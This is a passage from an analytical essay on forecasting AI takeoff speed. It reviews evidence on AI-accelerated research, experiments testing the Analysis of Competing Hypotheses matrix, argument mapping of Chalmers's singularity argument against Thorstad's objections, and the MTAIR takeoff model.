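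However, a second speed-up at OpenAI would barely change the case for slow build. To distinguish slow build from explosion, analysts need to know whether extra research labour produces less and less progress while growth in computing power stays the same. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's report made Davidson considerably more confident about the first stage and a little more confident about the third. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, where a shortage of computing power would show up, and still thinks an explosion may or may not happen. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger models, in which case progress would slow if training compute stopped growing.

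Few people have seen the evidence that bears most directly on that second stage. METR lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the material that Anthropic redacted. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR's finding on computing power concerns training, so how much goes to experiments, which slow build depends on, remains an open question.

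It would also help to know whether the speed-up extends to work that is hard to check. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI warns that tasks that are harder to verify may not have seen the same acceleration in 2024. If AI has doubled progress only on tasks that a computer can grade, research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, could become the next bottleneck.

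In Heuer's eighth step, the analyst names milestones in advance, and Anthropic has published one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The threshold for dramatic acceleration may be well placed as a safety trigger, but it comes too early to be a useful milestone for this dispute, because explosion, slow build and even fade all allow for one doubling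 of the pace. A second doubling within a year, without faster growth in computing power, would be much harder to explain under slow build or fade.

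## Does the matrix improve judgement when it is tested?

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called his method a "surprisingly effective, proven process", and the *Tradecraft Primer* later said that it "has proved to be a highly effective technique" when there is a lot of data to absorb. Mandel and colleagues point out that the primer cites no evidence for this. They and a few other researchers have since run controlled experiments. In most of these, people who used the matrix judged no better than people who worked however they liked. In one experiment, matrix users were much better at telling useful evidence from useless evidence, but their conclusions were no more accurate.

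### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues ran their 2018 experiment with fifty British intelligence analysts, who averaged 28 years of age and 14 months in the job. Half, chosen at random, took their organisation's course on the matrix and then had to work through all eight of Heuer's steps. The other half used whatever approach they preferred and took the course afterwards.

Each analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a detained person belonged to. The briefing gave each tribe's share of the local population: 5% Acanda, 20% Bango, 30% Conda and 45% Dengo. It also gave 12 facts about the detainee and how common each was in each tribe. For instance, the detainee was under 40, like 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. (The analysts were to assume that a truth serum had kept the detainee honest.)

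Bayes' rule, with the population shares as priors, gives the correct probabilities if the 12 facts are independent of each other within each tribe. These are 8% for Acanda, 15% for Bango, 46% for Conda and 31% for Dengo. The Dengo are the largest tribe, but the evidence makes Conda the most likely answer.

Analysts who used the matrix gave probabilities that were off from the correct ones by 0.26 on average (the mean absolute error), compared with 0.21 for analysts who did not use it. Taken at face value, this means that a random analyst from the matrix group had a 62% chance of doing worse than a random analyst from the other group. But a difference this large would turn up in about one experiment in seven even if the matrix had no effect, so the result does not show that the matrix does harm. There is also no sign of the benefit that agencies expect.

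Mandel and colleagues also checked how well participants ranked the hypotheses, which defenders could argue is the fairer test because Heuer meant the matrix for ranking, not for exact probabilities. On a scale where 1 means the right order and 0 means no relation to it, matrix users averaged 0.29 and the others 0.24, which is no real difference in a group of this size.

The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have totalled 100%, because the detainee belonged to exactly one, but the totals averaged 177% with the matrix and 154% without it. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, in which people who judge several specific possibilities one at a time tend to overestimate the probability of each. When the same analysts judged only whether the detainee came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two answers totalled close to 100%.

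The matrix did much better on a different measure. After giving their probabilities, the analysts rated how useful each of the 12 facts had been. The researchers compared these ratings with how much each fact improves the chance of naming the right tribe. The correlation averaged 0.68 for matrix users and 0.17 for the others, by far the largest difference in the experiment. Heuer's third step, rating each fact against every hypothesis in turn, seems to help analysts recognise which facts are useful, as he hoped.

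The matrix users made little use of what they had noticed. Among the other analysts, those who rated the facts well also tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but in the matrix group this link almost disappeared (−0.10). Mandel and colleagues suspect that the method directs analysts' attention to the rows but then has them combine the rows crudely, by adding up the minuses. They had not predicted this result and would like to see it replicated.

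### Repairing the answers afterwards

Anyone can correct probabilities that fail to add up, even after the analyst has finished. Mandel and colleagues used a method called coherentizing, which replaces the analyst's numbers with the closest set that obeys the rules of probability. In their example, an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2. The closest set that sums to 1 is found by subtracting 0.05 from each number, which gives 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25.

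"Closest" means the smallest straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the four squared changes, or 0.10 here. The same distance measures how incoherent the analyst was. Mandel and colleagues used it to give incoherent analysts less weight in a group average, with a weight of *e* to the power of −5 times the distance. Someone who answered 50% for all four tribes has a distance of 0.5 and would count for about 8% as much as a perfectly coherent colleague. This weighting did no better than a plain average.

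Coherentizing alone cut the mean absolute error across all fifty analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging all fifty analysts' coherentized answers lowered it to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the benefit from averaging came with the first two or three analysts. Coherentizing helped matrix users about twice as much as the others, because more of their error came from inflated totals. Afterwards, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

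Coherentizing can be risky when an unlikely outcome matters. Suppose a takeoff forecaster gives 5% to jump, 50% each to explosion and slow build, and 35% to fade, which adds up to 140%. Taking 10 points off each would leave jump at −5%, so the closest valid set puts jump at zero and subtracts the remaining surplus equally from the other three, leaving roughly 38%, 38% and 23%. Dividing every number by 1.4 instead gives about 4%, 36%, 36% and 25%, which keeps jump above zero. Simple division also did slightly better on the tribes, with an error of 0.13 instead of 0.15, and it seems the safer choice for takeoff.

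The 61% looks less impressive next to very simple alternatives. In the table below, the errors for equal probabilities and for population shares follow from the figures in the briefing, and Mandel and colleagues report the others.

| Source of the four probabilities | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Analysts with the matrix | 0.26 |
| Analysts without the matrix | 0.21 |
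| All fifty analysts, after coherentizing | 0.15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.13 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.10 |
| All fifty analysts, coherentized and averaged | 0.09 |

An analyst who ignored all 12 facts and wrote down 25% four times would have beaten the average analyst in either group. Copying the population shares from the briefing would have done almost as well as pooling fifty people's answers. Random numbers also improve if enough of them are coherentized and averaged. They settle near 25% each, and their error falls by around 60%, from 0.33 to about 0.13. Mandel and colleagues found the same in their simulations and warn against reading the improvement as the wisdom of crowds. But the crowd did show some wisdom, because its averaged answers ranked the tribes steadily better as the group grew, which never happened with random numbers.

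The table also shows a weakness in the experiment as a test of the matrix. Both groups did so badly that there was little good judgement for a technique to improve or spoil. When the researchers randomly shuffled each analyst's repaired numbers among the tribes, the error rose only from 0.13 to 0.16. They acknowledge that such uninformative answers made it harder to detect a difference between the groups.

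### Does it reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer mainly wanted the matrix to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or favouring evidence for what one already believes. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues tested whether it did. According to Mandel and colleagues' summary, the matrix reduced the bias in non-analysts but had no effect on analysts. The study had only 24 participants across four conditions, so both findings could easily be due to chance. Gregorio Convertino and colleagues published a study the same year on groups that used software to do their analysis together. It was also small and had no control group, so it cannot show what the matrix contributed.

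In Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment, which used an intelligence scenario, the matrix mitigated neither confirmation bias nor the serial-position effect, the tendency to weigh evidence differently depending on the order in which it arrives.

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), Maegherman and colleagues expected people judging a criminal case to favour incriminating evidence. Instead, participants in both conditions preferred questions about exonerating information and rated exonerating evidence as more important to their decision. The study therefore could not show whether the matrix reduces the expected bias. Participants also seem to have applied the matrix incorrectly, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to use than of how well it works for skilled users.

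Even the layout of the table may matter. In Dhami, Belton and colleagues' *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, 161 people saw the same kind of information in different arrangements. Those who saw hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns were significantly less likely to show confirmation bias than those who saw Heuer's arrangement, which is the reverse. Swapping the rows and columns is easy, but one experiment is weak evidence for redesigning the method.

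### Does it make reasoning more consistent?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, looked more closely at how the fifty analysts in the tribes experiment had used their information. Because both papers draw on the same analysts, they should count as one test. Analysts with the matrix were less likely to use the tribes' population shares, which is unsurprising because the table has no place for priors. Their final conclusions were also less likely to match the judgements they had made just before.

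Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, wanted to answer the complaint that real evidence never comes with exact percentages. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to play police analysts in six graffiti cases. In each case the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The file held a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants. Each informant had a reliability code from a NATO scale, which in these cases ranged from "completely reliable" to "reliability cannot be judged".

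Before seeing any case, participants gave their own probability for each phrase and code. The researchers could then calculate what each person ought to conclude from those probabilities. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75% and expects the unrated informant to be right 55% of the time and the reliable one 95%. If the background check and the unrated informant both point to a street artist but the reliable informant says the person is a gang member, Bayes' rule gives an 84% chance of a gang member.

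On average, participants' answers were 31 percentage points away from those their own estimates implied, and the matrix made no significant difference. They were far too cautious, giving answers that, rescaled to total 100%, were only 13 points from 50–50 in the typical case, when their own estimates implied 33. When they had to choose between gang member and street artist, their choices matched their stated probabilities 74% of the time, and the groups again did not differ significantly.

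The six cases formed three pairs, each with the same evidence but with the two hypotheses swapped. A consistent person would give mirror-image answers to the two cases in a pair. Matrix users missed this standard by 22 points on average, and the others by 18. The difference is small and at the edge of statistical significance, but it suggests that the matrix made people less consistent, when it is supposed to make analysis more systematic.

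Matrix users also gave weight to uninformative evidence. If an informant is no more accurate than a coin toss, that row should get the same rating under both hypotheses. Participants still rated the row in favour of whatever the informant had claimed, about a third as strongly as they did when the evidence was perfectly reliable.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Daniel Irwin, in which people playing analysts gave probabilities before and after using the matrix. Their answers became less coherent, and the group averages became less accurate. Matrix users also tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as independent evidence. When the researchers made the overlap more obvious, participants were even more likely to count the facts twice.

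### Other kinds of structure

Structure can still help, despite the matrix's poor record. A team funded by IARPA, the research agency of US intelligence, built a web tool called TRACE that lets people use its aids flexibly instead of in a set order. The written reasoning of TRACE users was better than that of people who worked unaided and that of people who followed a fixed sequence of steps. The fixed sequence resembled Heuer's method but had no matrix, and it let supporting evidence count in the ranking, so the result is evidence against rigid procedure more than against the matrix itself. A second limitation is that the team scored the quality of the reasoning, which can be good even when the answer is wrong.

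A US Air Force experiment did score answers as right or wrong. Nelson, Maresca and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs) as a Support System*, gave 75 online participants a short mystery story with four hidden clues. One group of 25 used "scaffolding", which meant stating the problem, proposing a solution, justifying it, evaluating it and then giving a final answer. Fifteen of them solved the mystery, compared with six of the 25 in the control group, who just read the story and answered. Eleven of the scaffolding group found the decisive clue, compared with one of the control group. The scaffolding group took about 15 minutes and the control group about 11.

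People who used a technique developed by Air Force specialists did no better than people who only read the story, although the technique took 21 minutes. Users could repeat the procedure up to four times. Only five did so, and four of them got the right answer, but people willing to repeat a dull procedure that often may have been the most careful readers. These results come from one easy story, and nobody in the experiment used the matrix.

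Training in probability has also helped analysts. Across eight problems in an earlier study by Mandel, only 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After brief training with natural sampling trees, 83% did. These trees replace percentages with counts of imaginary people. For the tribes, a tree might start with 1,000 inhabitants, of whom 300 are Conda, and then show that 270 of those 300 are under 40. The population share is built into the counts, so an analyst is less likely to forget it.

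### Why reviewers disagree

Stephen Coulthart judged the matrix much more favourably. In his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, he used a random sample of more than 2,000 studies to evaluate 12 techniques. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: the matrix, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. In a 2017 article he described the matrix as "found to be effective" with "a highly credible evidence base", a description Mandel and colleagues call unwarranted.

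A 2023 review of the same three techniques found experimental support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but none for the matrix. Another review, which identified six experiments in seven articles, concluded that the matrix as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgement and may harm it, although parts of it might help. The review recommended that agencies stop requiring analysts to learn or use the method.

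Some of this disagreement arises because Coulthart was writing before the experiments of 2018 to 2021, which produced most of the evidence against the matrix. Reviewers can also read the same result in opposite ways. In Lehner's experiment, the matrix reduced bias in some people but not in analysts, so a reviewer could find the result encouraging or discouraging depending on whose bias they care about. Mandel and colleagues would give the experiment little weight either way because it was so small.

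Coulthart's detailed findings are less favourable to the matrix than his headline finding. He reports that weighing evidence seems to matter more than searching for evidence against a hypothesis, and his experiment with 21 graduate students in intelligence studies gave a similar result. But the matrix's inconsistency score counts only the evidence against each hypothesis. If he is right, the matrix may help by making analysts consider each item carefully, and its scoring rule may be at fault where it fails. The tribes experiment fits that explanation quite well.

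Reviewers also disagree about what the matrix is supposed to improve. In a 2009 lecture, Heuer argued that accuracy is a poor test of a technique, partly because circumstances change after an analyst makes a judgement and partly because it is hard to say whether a probability was accurate. He preferred to judge techniques by the quality of the analysis. His argument has some merit for a single forecast, but it is a weak reply to the tribes experiment, where the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities.

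Mandel took part in several of the experiments described above, so they may not be fully independent, but Whitesmith's experiment and the one on legal decisions also found no benefit.

Many practitioners value the techniques for making reasoning transparent and prompting new insights, but doubt that they can replace expertise or intuition. Heuer recommended the matrix for controversial issues where analysts want to leave an audit trail. The experiments measured how well people judged after filling in a matrix, but not whether reading it helped their colleagues find mistakes they would otherwise have missed. That benefit is plausible, and it would be worth having even if the person filling in the matrix gained nothing.

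Agencies do not get even that benefit if analysts don't use the techniques. Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at a US intelligence agency, and one in three said they never used them. Analysts who had training in the techniques or believed in their value tended to use them more, while time pressure had no clear connection with use. The evidence so far suggests that analysts who use the techniques lose mostly time, and perhaps a little accuracy, although Mandel and Dhami report that people who teach these methods often take a "nothing to lose" attitude.

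### Language models with a toolbox of techniques

Researchers have also begun to give structured techniques to AI systems. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested 15 language models on 988 cases built from research papers, accident reports, company filings and accounts of computer outages. They removed the original conclusions and asked each model to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Each model answered directly in one mode, and in the other could choose from 12 techniques adapted from Heuer and Pherson's handbook, including the matrix, an assumptions check and devil's advocacy, and apply several in sequence.

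Another language model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into chess-style ratings. The techniques raised the rating of one weak model, Kimi K2.5, by 88 points, and the share of comparisons it won rose from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost 58 points, and its share fell from 72% to 57%. Nine models improved and six got worse, and the average change across all 15 was almost zero. The researchers found almost no relation between a model's initial strength and its gain, although the results for Kimi and Claude might suggest that structure helps weak reasoners and hinders strong ones.

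The type of case mattered more. In safety investigations, 12 of the 15 models did better with the techniques, while in biomedical research 13 of the 15 did worse. One possible reason is that the safety investigations asked for several hypotheses and the biomedical cases for only one, so techniques that generate alternatives were more useful in the safety investigations. The biomedical comparison is less trustworthy, because the AI judge's ranking of the models matched the human experts' ranking much less closely there than in finance or social science.

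Zhong and colleagues noticed a recurring problem, which they call candidate compression, in the models' working notes. A model would use the techniques to develop several promising explanations and then leave most of them out of its final answer. Human analysts could make the same mistake by carefully filling in a table and then reporting only the top-ranked hypothesis, which is why Heuer's seventh step is to report on all the hypotheses.

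These results do not isolate the effect of the matrix, because the models chose and combined techniques themselves. They also show how good a set of hypotheses looks to a judge, not which hypothesis is true. Still, anyone planning to have a language model fill in a takeoff matrix should compare its answers with and without the technique, because the effect depends so much on the model and the question.

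### From tribes to takeoff

Almost everything that made the tribes task a good experiment is missing from the takeoff dispute. The task had a known answer, the briefing supplied every likelihood, and the analysts finished in a single session. People forecasting takeoff have to invent the hypotheses, estimate the likelihoods and keep revising both for years, and they may never learn what the right probability was.

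Mandel and colleagues see no reason why the matrix should help with messy problems when it fails on a tidy one. That is a reasonable default, but the tidy problem had only 12 facts, which an analyst can look at all at once. When dozens of reports arrive over many months, a written table might at least keep analysts from forgetting the inconvenient ones. Nobody has tested the matrix on a problem of that size.

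The better ratings of evidence are the benefit most likely to carry over, and they would be useful even if nobody adds up a score. But the tribes experiment gives only limited support for this, because its analysts could read the relevant percentages from the briefing, while nobody can look up the probability of a doubling at Anthropic under fade.

Some of the errors seem at least as likely to occur in a matrix about AI takeoff. People in the tests counted two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence. The researchers could state that overlap exactly, but the overlap between METR's report and the forecasts that rely on it is much harder to measure. People also gave a worthless informant a third of full weight, which suggests that analysts could give too much weight to rows that rest on anonymous remarks from company employees.

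The matrix makes inflated totals easier to catch. People in the takeoff debate usually give a probability only for the outcome they are discussing, so no one notices whether their probabilities add up to 100%. A forecaster who would give 40% each to explosion, slow build and fade if asked about them separately has reached 120% before considering a jump. Writing down all the options together exposes this, but someone still has to check the sum. The analysts in the tribes experiment answered the four questions in immediate succession, and their totals still averaged well over 150%.

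It is also unclear how far results from new analysts and online volunteers apply to people who have studied AI forecasting for years. Karvetski and Mandel suspect that the matrix harms the judgement of the best analysts most, because it diverts their attention from the problem to the procedure, and that it may help the worst, but this hypothesis still needs to be tested.

Questions about AI whose answers are now known would allow a fairer trial. Researchers could give forecasters the evidence available on a certain date, ask how far some measure of AI progress would rise in the following six months, and have a random half use the matrix. The forecasters would have to estimate the likelihoods themselves, as they must with takeoff, but the researchers could score the answers. The forecasters must not already know the outcome, which limits the choice of questions.

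## What does argument mapping add, and what have maps of the takeoff dispute shown?

An argument map is a diagram with the conclusion at the top, the reasons beneath it, and lines showing which claims support or oppose others. Unlike the takeoff matrix, it has room for the premises that lead Patel from AI's mathematical proofs to rapid self-improvement, with a box for each.

Mapping Patel's argument takes six steps:

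1. Write the conclusion as a sentence that someone could deny, such as "AI will improve very fast at AI research."
2. Write a reason under it: "AI improved very fast at mathematics."
3. Look for unstated premises. The reason does not mention AI research, so something has to connect the two. Patel's connection is that results are easy to check in both fields. Written out, that becomes two premises: "AI improved very fast at mathematics because results there are easy to check" and "Results in AI research are easy to check too."
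4. Join the premises that work only together. These three make up one reason, because none of them supports the conclusion alone.
5. Keep separate reasons apart. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled supports the conclusion without any help from mathematics.
6. Attach each objection to the claim it disputes, and each reply to the objection it answers. The complaint that somebody must first define a measure of success belongs under "Results in AI research are easy to check too."

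For the third step, Van Gelder teaches that every important term in the conclusion must also appear in a premise, and that every term in a premise must also appear in another premise or in the conclusion. Applying the rule here reveals a seldom-discussed claim about what caused AI to improve at mathematics. It may have improved because results there are easy to check, or because companies spent heavily on it.

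An argument map joins premises that depend on each other and separates those that don't, so readers can see how much of the case an objection defeats. If a critic proves that results in AI research are hard to check, the whole argument from mathematics fails, but METR's finding is unaffected. In ordinary prose, readers can easily mistake the refutation of one reason for a refutation of the conclusion, or count the parts of one reason as separate reasons.

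### What the tests of argument mapping measured

Most of the evidence on argument mapping comes from university courses. In the early 2000s, van Gelder and colleagues at the University of Melbourne taught a one-semester critical thinking course built around mapping arguments with their own software. Students took a multiple-choice critical thinking test at the start and end of the course, and typically gained about 0.8 standard deviations. That gain would lift an average student's score above nearly four-fifths of the class's starting scores.

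Claudia Alvarez, in a 2007 master's thesis at the same university, pooled the results of many such courses. Average gains were nearly 0.8 standard deviations in courses with a lot of mapping practice and about a quarter of a standard deviation in ordinary philosophy courses. Most of these figures compare the same students before and after a course, without random assignment, and the mapping teachers believed in the method. Their students also got much more practice and feedback than a philosophy lecture provides, so mapping may explain only part of their gains.

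*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, a 2018 field study by Simon Cullen, Judith Fan and colleagues, compared undergraduates who took a 12-week seminar with a group who did not. The seminar students mapped passages from philosophy papers and got individual feedback every week. They improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than the comparison group on logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Markers who did not know which group a student was in also gave the seminar students' final essays much higher scores. Students were not assigned to the seminar at random, so more motivated ones may have chosen it, but the result is hard to dismiss because the test questions did not involve maps.

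IARPA's CREATE programme tried to turn this kind of work into tools for analysts. It funded four academic teams, including the one behind TRACE. Van Gelder's own team built SWARM, a platform on which groups draft rival analyses and comment on them without having to draw a map. A team led from Monash University built BARD, in which small groups draw a network of causes and effects and attach probabilities to it. In the main test, 25 teams using BARD and 58 people working alone solved three problems in probabilistic reasoning over five weeks. The BARD teams did better on all three, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. These effects are very large, but the experiment compared teams using BARD with individuals working without it, so it cannot show how much the diagrams contributed.

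None of these studies measured forecasting accuracy. The students had to work out what an argument claimed and whether its reasoning was sound. BARD's users gave probabilities, but the researchers had supplied the facts needed to work out the right answers. The evidence gives good reason to expect that people who map takeoff arguments will understand them better, but it is unknown whether they will then forecast takeoff more accurately.

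### Chalmers's argument, box by box

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion as explicit premises, so that opponents would have to name the one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument makes this map:

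- Conclusion: before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
  - Equivalence premise: there will be AI.
    - Reason: the brain is a machine; people will be able to emulate it; an emulation of it would be AI.
    - Separate reason: evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight; if evolution could do it, people can.
  - Extension premise: if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
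    - Reason: people will create AI by a method that they can easily improve; improving that method will produce AI+.
  - Amplification premise: if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
    - Reason: each system can design one that is more intelligent again by at least the same proportion; enough such steps add up to AI++; AI+ will run on much faster hardware than brains, so the steps will be quick.

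The conclusion needs all three premises. The two reasons for the equivalence premise are independent, so someone who thinks nobody will ever emulate a brain still has to answer the argument from evolution. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The extension premise also needs support, because some ways of creating human-level intelligence are hard to improve. People already do it by having children, but they cannot easily improve that method, and simulating a brain more accurately would not make it cleverer. People can improve machine learning, which produced today's systems.

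A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be almost empty.

The hardware premise is easy to overlook, but the argument supports no conclusion about speed without it. Chalmers adds it only after stating the main reasoning for amplification. He illustrates the effect of faster hardware with an old thought experiment, in which designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of the machines they run on. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one and the next six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Chalmers takes "soon" to mean within decades, so his argument does not rely on growth this fast. If sound,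 it counts against the fade hypothesis but does little to decide between explosion and slow build, because the slow-build hypothesis also predicts takeoff over several decades.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each system can design a successor that is 10% more intelligent, intelligence reaches more than a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail, the improvements shrink by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Intelligence then levels off about 21% above where it started. The first improvement is the same in both cases, so observing it alone would not distinguish them.

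### Which boxes Thorstad's objections belong in

Thorstad replies to Chalmers in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate. He also criticises Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. The table places each objection on the map, with a reply that a defender of the argument could make.

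| Objection | Where it belongs on the map | Available reply |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | The conclusion | The evidence may be strong enough |
| Good ideas become harder to find | The proportionality thesis | It need hold only for a limited number of steps |
| A single bottleneck slows the whole process | The proportionality thesis and the hardware premise | Even a limited speed-up could be very large |
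| Resources and physical laws set limits | Mostly "absent defeaters" | Human brains are probably far from those limits |
| Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power | None of the premises | The result depends on the scale used |
| Chalmers's evidence covers only one moment | The support for the proportionality thesis | Newer evidence exists |

The objection about ideas has the best supporting data. Thorstad cites research showing that US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen, and chips kept improving only because companies put in more labour and money. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same trend, because easy discoveries run out due to the nature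 of the problem, not who is working on it.

Chalmers had already called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replied that the thesis does not have to hold forever, only for enough steps to reach superintelligence. With 10% steps, it would have to hold about fifty times in a row. Thorstad does not deny that the thesis may have held at some point in the history of AI. So they disagree about how long it holds, which is a much narrower question than whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

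Chalmers offers little positive evidence. He points out that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers can partly answer this, because elsewhere in the paper he restates the argument without general intelligence. That version depends on a skill, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same skill, and on a link between that skill and the abilities people care about. It suits today's AI better, but the Turing example does not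 support it, because Turing's machines could not design anything. METR's finding about Anthropic would be better evidence, since it concerns AI that helps to build AI, but it also covers only one period at one company, so it does not show how long the effect will last.

Thorstad illustrates bottlenecks with a process in which nine-tenths of the parts can go faster and the rest cannot. If every part takes equal time, the process can never run more than ten times faster. That rules out unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year.

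Chalmers treats physical limits, such as shortages of energy or money, as defeaters, though he admits in a footnote that they could be classified differently. If they are defeaters, Thorstad could be right that shortages will stop the process and Chalmers's conclusion would still be true, because it applies only if there are no defeaters. Forecasting takeoff therefore requires estimating how likely the defeaters are. Chalmers thinks the most likely one is that people or AI systems will choose not to continue, which is similar to the government-ordered pause that had no column in the takeoff matrix.

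Thorstad's argument about computing power is weaker than it looks. He cites a study in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go and several scientific tasks. But the chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. This reply does not cover the scientific tasks. Chalmers had already observed that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one. In any case, he never relied on hardware trends, since he thought software was the main obstacle.

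The demand for extraordinary evidence amounts to a low prior on the conclusion, not an objection to any premise. An argument map, like Heuer's matrix, has no place to record a prior.

### A map of the whole dispute

Chalmers's argument is one line of reasoning in a much larger debate. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to map the rest. Its researchers started from a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and built a larger one in Analytica, a program for decision models. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes their aim as mapping the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they relate to each other.

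An arrow in this diagram means something different from a line in an argument map. It shows that learning about one box should change the probability of another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, an arrow runs from the date of high-level AI to the number of breakthroughs still needed for it. An early date does not cause the number to be small, but someone who expects high-level AI soon should expect few remaining breakthroughs. ("High-level" here means able to do almost all economically relevant information work that humans do.)

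The takeoff part, described in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, answers four questions.

The diagram shows several ways a discontinuity could occur around the arrival of high-level AI, even without self-improvement. Progress may depend on a last missing piece, as it would with brain emulation, where 99% of an emulation presumably does not give anything like 99% of the ability. Few breakthroughs may remain, so that the last one is a large step. Computing power may also have accumulated before any system can make use of it, though the researchers think this would only enlarge a jump that has some other cause.

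Will there be an intelligence explosion? On the software path there will be one if high-level AI arrives and three conditions hold:

- improvements in intelligence do not become harder at a rapidly growing rate
- there is no ceiling on intelligence or its practical uses barely above the human level
- further improvement depends mainly on earlier improvements in intelligence, and not on outside factors such as physical processes that nobody can speed up.

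These conditions are nearly the opposite of Thorstad's objections about scarce ideas, physical limits and bottlenecks, although the project drew its map before his paper appeared. There is also a hardware path, in which AI researchers design better chips that run more AI researchers.

The diagram's estimate of economic growth depends on whether there is an explosion. If there is, growth is assumed to accelerate along with AI. If not, the estimate starts from the speed-ups that came with agriculture and industry, which by themselves would suggest an economy that doubles in days to weeks, and is then adjusted for how hard AI is to improve.

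Advanced AI is unlikely to be distributed among many comparable systems if there is a discontinuity, because one project would reach the discontinuity first. High fixed costs and secrecy also favour concentration, while easy imitation makes it less likely. An intelligence explosion makes it harder for others to catch up but does not guarantee a single leader, since every project might accelerate equally.

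The project then placed four well-known positions on these questions, according to its own reading of what people had said in public:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
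| AI distributed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table shows that Yudkowsky and Christiano, often presented as opposites on takeoff, both expect an explosion. They differ over whether a jump comes first, whether the economy has time to double on the way and whether one project ends up alone. Hanson denies the explosion but still expects an economy that doubles within months, which would be far faster growth than any in industrial history. Calling him a takeoff sceptic would mislead readers who care mostly about the economy.

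Some of the diagram's assumptions are now outdated. It ties economic growth closely to AI capability, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats capability and its spread through the economy as separate disputes. Modest capabilities could transform the economy if firms adopted them quickly. Conversely, national productivity figures have so far remained ordinary despite the doubling at Anthropic.

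*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, has since examined the discontinuity question. It identifies thresholds as the most compelling reason to expect a jump, since some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. Its example is that asking a model to reason step by step helps only above a certain model size. But performance with this method improves smoothly as models grow, and the threshold is just the size at which it overtakes the older way of prompting. Thresholds are also common elsewhere, while discontinuities are rare, so the paper argues that a jump is unlikely.

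### How far the numbers got

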